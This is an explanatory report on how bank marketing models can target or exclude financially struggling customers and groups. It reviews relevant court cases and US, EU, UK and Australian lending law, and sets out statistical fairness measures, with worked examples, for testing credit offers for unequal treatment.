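Late payments, overdrafts, betting deposits and payday loans suggest that a customer is struggling, and a marketing model can also use them to predict that the customer is likely to want credit. The table gives examples of how a bank could respond to the same signal.

| Signal | Help | Sales message |
|---|---|---|
| Late card payment | Reminder, waived fee or payment plan | Loan to cover the payment |
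| Repeated overdrafts | Balance alerts and a way to pay down the debt | Larger overdraft |
| Frequent betting | Gambling block and no limit increases | Higher credit limit |
| Payday loans | Debt advice or a cheaper small loan | Another expensive loan |

A model trained to predict responses will tend towards the right-hand column. People who are short of cash accept more loan offers, so signs of financial distress raise their scores. If the bank wants to offer help instead, it has to add a rule that overrides the score.

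David Harris, an Australian roofer who earned about A$70,000 a year, told the Commonwealth Bank of Australia on 21 October 2016 that he was a problem gambler and did not want higher credit limits until he had recovered. On 1 December, the bank wrote to invite him to apply for an increase, according to the judgment of the Federal Court of Australia. On 20 January 2017, it raised his limit from A$27,100 to A$35,100, as ASIC (2020), Australia's financial conduct regulator, set out in its claim.

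Bright Law's *Case note* reports that the bank had not formally recorded what Harris said and that the information never reached its credit decision systems. The court ordered the bank to pay A$150,000, according to ASIC's *CBA ordered to pay $150,000 for credit limit increase*. The judge found that the conduct was "not systematic, deliberate or covert", according to Bolza's (2020) *CBA fined $150,000 for increasing problem gambler’s credit card limit*. That finding is consistent with marketing that continued because nobody had stopped it, a harm that a regulator looking only for bad intentions would have missed.

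In one US case, companies deliberately used late mortgage payments to choose whom to target. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2008 and early 2010 the credit reporting agency Equifax sold lists of people who were 30, 60 or 90 days late on their mortgages. The buyer, Direct Lending Source, resold some of the lists to companies that used them to pitch debt relief and changes to loan terms. Equifax sold more than 17,000 lists and paid $393,000 to settle, while Direct Lending Source paid $1.2 million, according to American Banker's *Equifax Settles Charges it Improperly Sold Lists*. Companies that charge struggling homeowners for debt relief can make their situation worse, so an offer presented as help may still harm the customer.

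Britain requires some signals to lead to help. Under rules from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, banks must look for customers who use overdrafts repeatedly and show signs of financial strain, and then contact them about ways to reduce the cost. Card companies must also contact customers who have paid more in interest and charges than they have repaid of their debt over 18 months. If the debt persists, the company must offer a way to repay it faster. These rules use the same records that feed a marketing profile. (Bans on exploitative practices and unrequested credit are a separate matter.)

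### When an offer to someone in difficulty helps

A bank that stops contacting people in difficulty may leave them with more expensive debt. Suppose Ana owes €2,000 on an overdraft at 35% and repays it in 12 equal monthly payments, with about €399 in interest. If the bank noticed the overdraft and offered her a loan at 8% on the same schedule, she would pay about €88 in interest, saving over €300. The bank could make that offer only by using data about her difficulties.

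Experiments give this argument some support. In *Expanding Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts*, a lender randomly approved loans for some people who would not otherwise have received them. These borrowers were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to suffer severe hunger, and the loans appear to have been profitable. The researchers advise caution about the results, but the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that lending to people on the margin of approval must harm them.

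Whether a lower interest rate prevents default is less clear. *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates* (Aydın, 2024) found that late payments in a randomised debt relief programme responded most to a rate cut, even though other forms of relief reduced the payments by more. By contrast, *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* found that even large rate cuts in a nationwide experiment in Mexico did not reduce default among the newest borrowers on a card that accounted for 15% of the country's first-time formal loans. Doubling the minimum payment did not reduce default either, but losing a job had a large effect on it.

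The two results are compatible if the borrowers had different problems. A lower rate helps someone whose debt costs too much, but does little for someone who has just lost their income. A bank that sees Ana's salary stop might help her more by pausing her payments than by offering her even a cheap loan.

A cheaper loan can also leave a customer deeper in debt. If Ana uses the loan to pay off her overdraft and then runs it up to €2,000 again, she owes twice as much as before. The bank can reduce this risk by lowering the overdraft limit as she repays the loan. If it leaves the old limit open and she borrows again, it earns interest on both debts, and it is hard to tell whether the offer was helpful or exploitative without looking at what happened afterwards.

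### What data would decide a case

The best way to test whether an offer harms customers is to withhold it from a randomly chosen comparison group, as the bank in Aydın's experiment did. Banks that use uplift models already need such a group, so the extra work is mainly recording harm as well as sales.

Suppose a bank contacts 10,000 customers about a loan and leaves out 10,000 similar ones. After 12 months, the records show:

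| | Contacted | Not contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who took the loan | 300 | 100 |
| Average interest and fees paid to all lenders | €212 | €200 |
| Customers in arrears with any lender | 250 | 210 |

The campaign produced 200 extra loans, and the contacted customers paid €120,000 more in total, or €600 for each extra loan. Forty more people were in arrears, one for every five extra loans. The bank should compare everyone it contacted with everyone it left out, because comparing only borrowers with non-borrowers would mix the effect of the offer with the differences between people who want a loan and people who don't.

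The figures must include borrowing from other lenders, which the bank can check through credit files. If a new loan replaces a more expensive one elsewhere, the bank's income rises while the customer's total cost falls. In that case the average in the second row would be lower for the contacted group. The bank would also need more customers in the comparison to be sure about arrears, because a gap of 40 could just about arise by chance.

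Higher costs and more arrears together are strong evidence for the second condition, that customers are worse off. Higher costs alone are harder to judge, since the customers may have bought something worth the interest. The bank could ask a sample of both groups about missed bills, lost jobs and whether they would make the same choice again.

The bank needs separate evidence for the first condition. To check whether customers misjudge costs, it could ask them at signing what they expect to pay over the year and compare their answers with what they actually pay. It could also adapt Yin's method and send a random half of the customers a message that states the likely total cost in euros, based on how similar customers have used the product. If far fewer people in that half take the loan than in the other, its sales depended partly on customers underestimating the cost. To check for a lack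 of alternatives, the bank can count how many borrowers qualified for a cheaper product, starting with its own products.

Twelve months may be too short for a card with a low introductory rate, because the higher rate may have only just started. The bank should follow both groups for at least a year after the introductory rate ends, and withhold the offer from the second group until the follow-up ends.

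## Which discriminatory or exploitative offers are unlawful?

An offer that pushes customers into arrears or goes mostly to men is not necessarily unlawful. Data protection law governs how a bank builds its profiles, while equality, lending and consumer law determine whether it may make a particular offer or leave someone out. These laws differ widely between countries, and the American rules changed sharply in 2026.

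### How US lending law came to cover marketing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned discrimination only by sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, age and the other protected characteristics in 1976. The Act protects applicants for credit, so a lender could have evaded it by discouraging people from applying. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that rewrote this part of the law, gives the example of a sign outside a lender's office offering credit only to people under 65. Without a ban on discouragement, someone who read the sign and walked away would arguably have no claim.

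In 1975, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B barred lenders from making statements that would discourage a reasonable person, because of a protected characteristic, from applying. In 1985, the Federal Reserve's official commentary extended the ban to "acts or practices". Regulators later used the ban against redlining, treating a lender's choice of where to open branches and advertise as a signal of who was welcome. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* gives other examples of discouragement, such as sending people of colour to a different office to apply. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about a mortgage lender's radio shows that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers discouraging people who have not yet applied.

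Regulation B had also recognised disparate impact since 1977, as the "effects test". The bank that sent card letters to David but not to Elena would have done badly on this test, because a fairer model would also have earned it more. But Elena might still have lost her case, because Regulation B tied the test to judgements of creditworthiness and generally did not cover pre-screened offers.

### What the 2026 rule changed

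The CFPB published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. A lender still breaks the rule if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

A bank that leaves out certain postcodes to avoid Black customers is therefore not protected just because postcodes look neutral. If its propensity model gives the same postcodes low scores because few people there answered earlier letters, the bank has probably not broken the rule, even if it knows the effect on Black customers. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Courts may well apply the same idea here.

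Discouragement now covers only words and images, so a decision about where to advertise no longer counts. A statement counts only if the lender directs it at applicants or prospective applicants and knows, or has reason to know, that it would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The new commentary adds that encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage people who were not meant to receive the message. The commentary also lists permitted statements, such as support for the local police and advice to check a neighbourhood's crime statistics. Critics noted that these closely resemble the remarks in the radio case.

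The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, an exception in the Act that lets lenders reserve credit for people who would otherwise struggle to get it. A bank could previously offer business loans on easier terms to women only, for example. For-profit lenders may no longer select people for such programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex, so a bank that finds its card offers have mostly gone to men can't make up for it with a programme for women. If lenders use another protected characteristic, such as age, they need evidence that each borrower would have gone without credit because of it. The CFPB withdrew its earlier guidance on these programmes in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

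### The arguments for and against the rule

The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law refers to the consequences of an action and not only to the motives behind it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar language, and the Federal Reserve had based the effects test on its legislative history alone. The CFPB also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which may be unconstitutional, and could hold back AI models that would widen access to credit.

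The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in one of two lawsuits against the rule, replies that courts and regulators accepted the effects test for 50 years. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs*, the 1971 Supreme Court ruling that established disparate impact in employment law, as a guide to applying the Act. The centre also points out that the Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*.

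That last point is weak, because the phrase was the Court's own, and the employment law it was interpreting does mention practices that adversely affect workers. The Senate report is much better evidence for the critics. But today's Supreme Court gives more weight to a law's text than to its history, so the CFPB has a fair chance of winning on disparate impact. Still, the CFPB's opinion doesn't settle the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, and that borrowers can still sue under the Act itself.

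The CFPB's argument on discouragement is less convincing. It reasons that an advertisement cannot discourage people who never see it, which may be true, but Elena's problem is that she never hears about the card. The CFPB concedes that "certain groups of consumers may be excluded from advertising campaigns" and may not learn about every product available. Asked about digital targeting, it says the "knows or should know" standard addresses the risk. But that standard applies only to statements, and a bank that leaves Elena off a mailing list has made no statement to her.

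The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and did not answer them properly, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October, while the first was still under way.

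### What federal law still forbids

Disparate treatment remains illegal, but the Act's protection may now depend on whether the customer already borrows. Regulation B counts anyone who has received credit as an applicant, so a bank that raised limits only for its male cardholders would be discriminating against applicants, but one that emailed a card offer only to men, none of whom had borrowed from it, might not be. The National Consumer Law Center reads the rule as allowing lenders to exclude people from credit advertising because of a protected characteristic. Much older civil rights laws still forbid intentional racial discrimination in contracts, including loans.

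The Fair Housing Act offers more protection for mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out how to prove disparate impact under the Act in a 2013 rule, but HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate impact regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) lists the affected text, including a sentence confirming that a practice can be illegal because of its effect, even without discriminatory intent. Removing the text would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. A bank that uses one model to market both cards and mortgages therefore faces disparate impact claims under federal law over the mortgages, but possibly not over the cards.

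The FTC has also stopped pursuing disparate impact cases (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026), so people harmed by such a practice will probably have to bring those claims themselves or turn to their state.

The main federal law against exploitative offers is the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. A practice is abusive if, for example, the lender takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's failure to understand the costs or inability to protect their own interests. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by wider benefits. These definitions resemble the two conditions for exploitation, that the lender profits from a customer's mistake and that the customer ends up worse off, but a regulator doesn't have to prove both.

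Ranking Greta above Farid because she will pay more interest is not abusive in itself. A bank would be at greater legal risk if its records showed that customers like her consistently expected to pay far less than they did, and it designed its letters around that mistake. This law is of little use against discrimination. In 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that the CFPB could not treat discrimination as an unfair practice.

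### State law

Every state except Mississippi has its own law against credit discrimination, according to the National Consumer Law Center, though some of these laws do not clearly cover disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful in New York. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

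In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. It also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and change how it oversees them. The case concerned loan approvals, but a marketing model that used the same college data could also leave Black and Hispanic customers with fewer offers.

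New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 for lending, housing and employment, including decisions made with automated tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026).

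The association has a point when the only way to close a gap is to treat people differently by race, but many corrections do not require this. For example, to reach Elena, the bank only had to record who had received its earlier letters.

State officials can also act against national banks, within limits. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks under state fair-lending law but could not demand their records on his own authority. The limit on demanding records matters for marketing because evidence about who received an offer is usually in the bank's own files.

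### The EU's new rules on consumer credit

Member states had to apply the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including credit cards and overdrafts, but not mortgages. Banks follow the national laws that implement it, so the details vary by country.

Under the directive, a bank must tell customers clearly when it uses automated processing of their data to personalise an offer. Ana would learn that a computer had tailored the 35% overdraft to her. The directive doesn't require the bank to tell her that a similar customer saw a loan at 8%, though that information would be far more useful to her.

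The directive also bans granting credit without the customer's request and explicit agreement. Examples in its preamble include sending people pre-approved cards they did not ask for and unilaterally raising a card or overdraft limit. The automatic limit increases common in the United States would therefore be illegal under the directive, but a bank may advertise a higher limit and invite the customer to request it.

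Before lending, the bank must assess whether the customer can repay, and it must do so in the customer's interest as well as its own. It must use relevant and proportionate information about income, spending and other financial circumstances. It may not use special category data or information from social networks. The bank could consider Ana's late payment, but not an inference about her health from her pharmacy visits. These restrictions do not apply to the choice of advertisements, which data protection law governs.

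The directive bans discrimination against people who request, enter into or hold a credit agreement so, much like the American Act, it leaves a gap for people who never received an offer. Other EU laws prohibit direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in services, as well as indirect discrimination, which broadly corresponds to disparate impact. The law on sex discrimination in services does not cover the content of advertising, but it is unclear whether this exclusion extends to a bank's choice of who receives an advertisement.

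### Where does a pre-approved offer fall under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores but not marketing. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Lenders will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, and customers will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

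A pre-approved card offer can involve both kinds of system. Suppose a bank uses a model to find customers whose chance of default is below 3%, and promises them a card. That model evaluates creditworthiness, so it is high-risk. If the bank then uses a propensity model to pick the customers most likely to respond, that model is a marketing system and is not on the high-risk list.

A single score that combines a customer's chance of responding with expected interest and losses is hard to classify. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so the bank could describe the score as marketing. That would be reasonable if anyone left off the marketing list could apply for the same card and receive a fresh assessment. If the bank issues the card only to people on the list, the score determines who gets credit, and high-risk seems the better classification. A shared model like PRAGMA would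 need the same analysis for each task.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of targeting advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial difficulty. The ban applies even if the effect is unintended, so a bank could break it by using a ranking model that nobody designed to cause harm. But a regulator would have to show that the harm was significant and that the system distorted customers' choices, and a high price alone would not prove that.

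### The UK's duty to deliver good outcomes

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The claimant does not have to prove intent. The Act covers services, including banking, although financial companies have more freedom to treat people differently by age. Someone who never heard about a credit card may struggle to show that she sought the service. An existing customer has a better argument, because the offers in her app are arguably part of the service she already receives.

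The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, covers marketing more directly. It requires companies to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. They must design each product for a defined group of customers, check that it offers fair value and make sure that customers can understand the information they receive. A card offer that explains its main costs in difficult language on the back of the letter could breach the last of these requirements.

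Companies must also monitor whether any group of customers gets worse results than others. Under the regulator's guidance, a company may breach the duty if its algorithms amplify bias and produce systematically worse results for some groups without objective justification. Unlike the American Act, the duty also covers customers who have not applied. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service but cannot sue over a breach of the duty itself, so enforcement depends largely on what the regulator chooses to investigate.

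### Australia's ban on invitations

Since July 2018, Australia has banned card companies from inviting customers to raise their credit limits, even if the customer has agreed to receive such invitations. David Harris, the roofer who had told his bank about his gambling, received his letter under older rules that allowed invitations with the customer's consent. The court penalised the bank for failing to lend responsibly, and today the letter itself would also be illegal.

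The ban is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove that a particular customer was harmed. It also stops invitations to people who would use a higher limit well, though they can still ask for one. The ban covers only credit cards, so a bank can still advertise a personal loan to a customer like Harris, subject to its other duties.

### Three offers under five sets of rules

The table applies these rules to three earlier examples. In the first, a bank sends card letters to men like David and not to women like Elena because of a flaw in its data. In the second, it offers a high-cost loan to people who would qualify for its low-rate card, most of them from one ethnic group. In the third, it sends Harris the letter inviting him to raise his limit. In all three, the bank did not intend to discriminate.

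| | Card letters to men only | High-cost loan, mostly to one ethnic group | Invitation to a problem gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Probably lawful | Probably lawful unless unfair, deceptive or abusive | Lawful in principle; bank must check he can afford the minimum payments |
| US states that recognise disparate impact | Possibly unlawful | Probably unlawful if need and risk do not explain the gap | Depends on state consumer law |
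| European Union | Unclear | Possible indirect discrimination; banned if AI exploits hardship and causes significant harm | Allowed, but bank must assess his finances before lending |
| United Kingdom | Possible indirect discrimination | Probable breach of the Consumer Duty | Probable breach of the Consumer Duty |
| Australia | Possible indirect discrimination | Possible indirect discrimination | Banned |

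The first two columns are predictions, since these laws mostly developed around decisions that people made about applicants. If the loan in the second example were a mortgage, the answer under US federal law would change to possible disparate impact. Even where the first offer may be unlawful, Elena would have to show that the letters went mainly to men, and the bank may never have measured this.

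## How is unequal treatment in marketing measured?

A bank that logs its offers can quickly count how many went to each group, provided it knows or can estimate each customer's group. The harder choices are whom to compare, whether the offer is a benefit, and what to assume about people the bank never contacted. The invented bank with 80,000 customers in group A and 20,000 in group B shows how much these choices matter.

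### The adverse impact ratio

The most common measure compares selection rates:

selection rate = people selected / people who could have been selected

adverse impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the comparison group

The bank offered its low-rate card to 9,000 customers in group A (11.25% of the group) and 1,000 in group B (5%). The ratio of the two rates is 5 / 11.25 = 0.44, so customers in group B were less than half as likely to receive the offer.

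Analysts often compare this ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule from hiring guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. In the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

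These guidelines may soon be withdrawn. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the US government's personnel office, then removed them from its own hiring rules. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers will still face disparate impact claims without them, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

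The guidelines never applied to lending. Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, noted that US financial regulators had not said how large a disparity had to be before it became a concern. Lenders use the ratio, but the fair-lending staff interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) worked with different thresholds. A ratio of 0.8 is therefore a convenient warning level for a bank, but it has no special legal force.

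A separate test checks whether a gap could be due to chance. It divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

p_A and p_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of customers, and p is the overall rate, 10%. The gap is 6.25 percentage points and its standard error is 0.24, so z is about 26. Analysts usually treat a z above 2 as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one less than once in 20 tests.

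Banks have so many customers that even tiny gaps can be statistically significant on this test. If 10.1% of group A and 9.6% of group B received the card offer, z would be 2.1, but the ratio of the two rates would be 0.95. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, focused on the ratio for this reason.

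In a small sample, the ratio is less reliable than z. If the bank had only 80 customers in group A and 20 in group B, the original rates would mean nine offers to A and one to B. The ratio would still be 0.44, but z would be 0.8, and one more offer to group B would raise the ratio to 0.89.

### Choosing the denominator

Lenders can calculate selection rates among applicants. Marketing has no applications, so the bank has to choose which customers to count in the denominator. Suppose 24,000 customers in group A and 4,000 in group B would qualify for the low-rate card, and the offer went only to customers who qualify. Of those who qualify, 37.5% in group A and 25% in group B received the offer, so the ratio of B's rate to A's rises from 0.44 to 0.67.

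The rest of the gap comes from the eligibility criteria. In group A, 30% of customers qualify, compared with 20% in group B, which is also a ratio of 0.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives the original 0.44. Because the ratios are equal, the criteria and the choice among eligible customers contribute equally to the gap.

The bank could narrow the denominator further by counting only eligible customers whom its propensity model scores as likely to respond. Suppose group A has 12,000 such customers and group B has 1,400.

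| Who is in the denominator | Rate in A | Rate in B | Ratio | What the bank assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 11.25% | 5% | 0.44 | Anyone could be a suitable customer for the card |
| Customers who qualify | 37.5% | 25% | 0.67 | The eligibility criteria are fair |
| Customers who qualify and are likely to respond | 75% | 71% | 0.95 | The criteria and the propensity model are both fair |

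A narrow denominator can make a bank's marketing look fairer, because the comparison can't detect unequal treatment caused by the filters that decide who is counted. If the bank counted only people who passed every filter, everyone counted would have received the offer, and the ratio would be 1 for any campaign. With David and Elena, counting only likely responders would have hidden the model's mistake about Elena.

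Calculating offer rates over a broad group of people helps a bank's critics, because they can then blame the bank for differences in income or debt that it did not cause.

Skanderson and Ritter suggest starting with people who meet the lender's basic requirements, which leaves out anyone who is underage, has no valid address, has opted out of offers or already holds one of the lender's cards. They think a lender could also leave out people who fail its minimum credit criteria, unless staff sometimes override those criteria. They would still test the models that predict response and profit.

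This division is sensible, except that Skanderson and Ritter also leave out people with no credit history. Blattner and Nelson found that thin credit files are more common among minority applicants, so this exclusion could hide part of a gap between groups.

Analysts face the same problem when they use statistics to compare similar customers. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), adjusting for too little or too much can distort the result. In its example of redlining, an analysis that compared only borrowers in the same neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders had discriminated by choosing neighbourhoods. Similarly, a bank shouldn't adjust for how often customers have clicked on its card advertisements, because clicks partly reflect its past choices about who saw them.

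### When selection is bad news

The bank offered its high-cost loan to 5% of group A and 12.5% of group B. If it applied the four-fifths rule mechanically, it would conclude that group A was at a disadvantage, because group A's rate is only 0.4 times group B's, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The rule was written for jobs, which people generally want, so it can mislead when applied to offers of high-cost loans.

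For a harmful offer, the bank should compare the rates at which people in each group receive it, and treat a ratio above 1.25 (the inverse of 0.8) as a warning. Comparing the shares who did not receive the offer can hide unequal treatment. In this example, 95% of group A and 87.5% of group B did not receive the loan offer, a ratio of 0.92, which looks acceptable. When a bank contacts only a small share of its customers, nearly everyone in both groups goes without the offer, so this ratio will be close to 1 even if one group receives far more bad offers.

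A high ratio doesn't show that the loan is harmful, because it may be an improvement for customers whose only alternative is a payday loan. The case against the bank is stronger if its customers could have had the low-rate card.

### Measuring steering

A steering measure looks only at people who qualify for the better product and asks which product the bank offered them:

steering rate = qualified people offered only the worse product / qualified people offered either product

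Suppose 1,200 loan offers in group A and 1,500 in group B went to people who qualified for the low-rate card, and nobody received both offers.

| Customers who qualify for the low-rate card | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the low-rate card | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Offered only the high-cost loan | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Offered neither | 13,800 | 1,500 |
| Steering rate | 12% | 60% |

Among customers who qualified for the card and heard from the bank, those in group B were five times as likely to hear only about the expensive loan. Among customers who did not qualify for the card, the bank offered the loan to 5% of group A and 6.25% of group B, a fairly small difference. Most of the original gap in loan offers therefore came from people who qualified for the card, the better product.

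Examiners using the FDIC manual similarly check whether a mortgage lender refers people to products such as interest-only loans when they could have qualified for traditional mortgages. For credit cards, Skanderson and Ritter suggest checking whether lenders steer people towards secured cards, which require a deposit, and whether customers who prove creditworthy can later move to a better card.

### Comparing scores

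Selection rates depend on where the bank sets its cut-off. The standardised mean difference compares the scores themselves, and *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that it has a precedent in US credit:

standardised mean difference = (average score in A − average score in B) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the card model scores customers from 0 to 100. The average is 50 in group A and 41.4 in group B, and the standard deviation is 20, so the standardised mean difference is 8.6 / 20 = 0.43. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a single cut-off gives these results:

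| Share of A contacted | Share of B contacted | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 11.25% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.29% | 0.29 |

The ratio falls as a campaign becomes more selective, even if the scores stay the same. A bank that tests its model on a broad campaign could underestimate the gap in a narrow one. The standardised mean difference doesn't show whether the gap in scores reflects a real difference between customers.

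### Comparing predictions with what customers do

Several measures use outcomes, such as whether a customer takes the card. **Equal opportunity** means that the bank reaches the same share of interested people in each group:

P(selected | would take the card, A) = P(selected | would take the card, B)

David and Elena's bank had 10,000 customers like David and 10,000 like Elena, and could have sold the card to 1,000 in each group. Its second campaign reached 100% of the interested customers in David's group and 0% of those in Elena's.

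**Calibration by group** means that a score has the same meaning for everyone. Among customers with a predicted response rate of 3%, about 3% should respond in each group:

P(would take the card | score = s, A) = P(would take the card | score = s, B) = s

The bank's model underestimated both customers, but Elena by more: it predicted 4% for David and 2% for Elena, when the true figure for both was 10%. Calibration is a weak safeguard by itself. A model could be perfectly calibrated for group B by giving every customer in it the group's average response rate, yet fail to identify those who particularly wanted the card.

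Comparing response rates only among the people a bank contacted can give a misleading measure of unequal treatment. If recipients in group B respond more often, the model may have set them a higher bar, but response rates can also differ when the bar is the same. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives an example in which a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. Borrowers in one group then repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because the first group has more people far above the cut-off.

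**Equal uplift** compares how much the campaign changes what customers do:

extra cards per customer = selection rate × average uplift among those selected

If a letter has a larger effect on one group than on another, a bank must write to different shares of the two groups to produce the same number of extra cards per customer. Suppose a bank has 80,000 customers in group A and 20,000 in group B, and a letter raises the chance of taking the card by 3 percentage points in group A and 2 in group B. If the bank sends 9,000 letters to group A and 1,000 to group B, group A takes 270 extra cards, or 3.4 per 1,000 customers, and group B takes 20, or 1 per 1,000. To match group A's rate, the bank would have to write to 3,375 customers in group B, which is 17% of that group, compared with 11% of group A.

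*Uplift modeling with continuous treatments* (2024) tested limits on differences between groups, either in the treatment they received or in the results. Stricter limits of either kind reduced the total uplift, and the reduction was larger when the groups responded more differently. The fairness of results that the model estimated also differed from the fairness actually achieved, so a bank should check the results of its campaigns as well as its forecasts.

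The same approach can be used to measure harm. *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) describes a case study of marketing for a personal loan, part of a project convened by Singapore's financial regulator. The researchers measured how much the marketing raised the default rate, overall and in groups at particular risk, by comparing borrowers who responded to it with "walk-in" customers. But these two groups may differ in other ways, so a randomised comparison would be more reliable.

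### Why the measures conflict

A bank cannot generally satisfy all of these measures at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for three conditions. Applied to a card campaign, they are:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who would take the card have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would not take the card have the same average score in both groups.

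All three can hold only if the model predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, which is the share of people who would take the card.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of people who would take the card, and s₀ the average score of those who wouldn't. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group must equal p:

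p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₀ = p

Rearranging gives

p = s₀ / (1 − s₁ + s₀)

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect model, where s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, so the fraction is 0 / 0 and p can differ between the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if the predictions are almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal.

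Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related result while studying a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. In marketing terms, her equation is:

share of uninterested people contacted = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of interested people contacted

Precision is the share of contacted people who take the card. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B would take it, and the bank achieves the same precision and reaches the same share of interested people in both groups.

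| Per 1,000 customers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would take the card if contacted | 200 | 100 |
| Contacted | 240 | 120 |
| Contacted and take the card | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Share of interested people contacted | 60% | 60% |
| Share of uninterested people contacted | 15% | 6.7% |

Uninterested people in group A are more than twice as likely to receive a letter as those in group B, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.5. If the bank wrote to more uninterested people in group B until the two groups had equal values in the last row, its precision in group B would fall to 31%.

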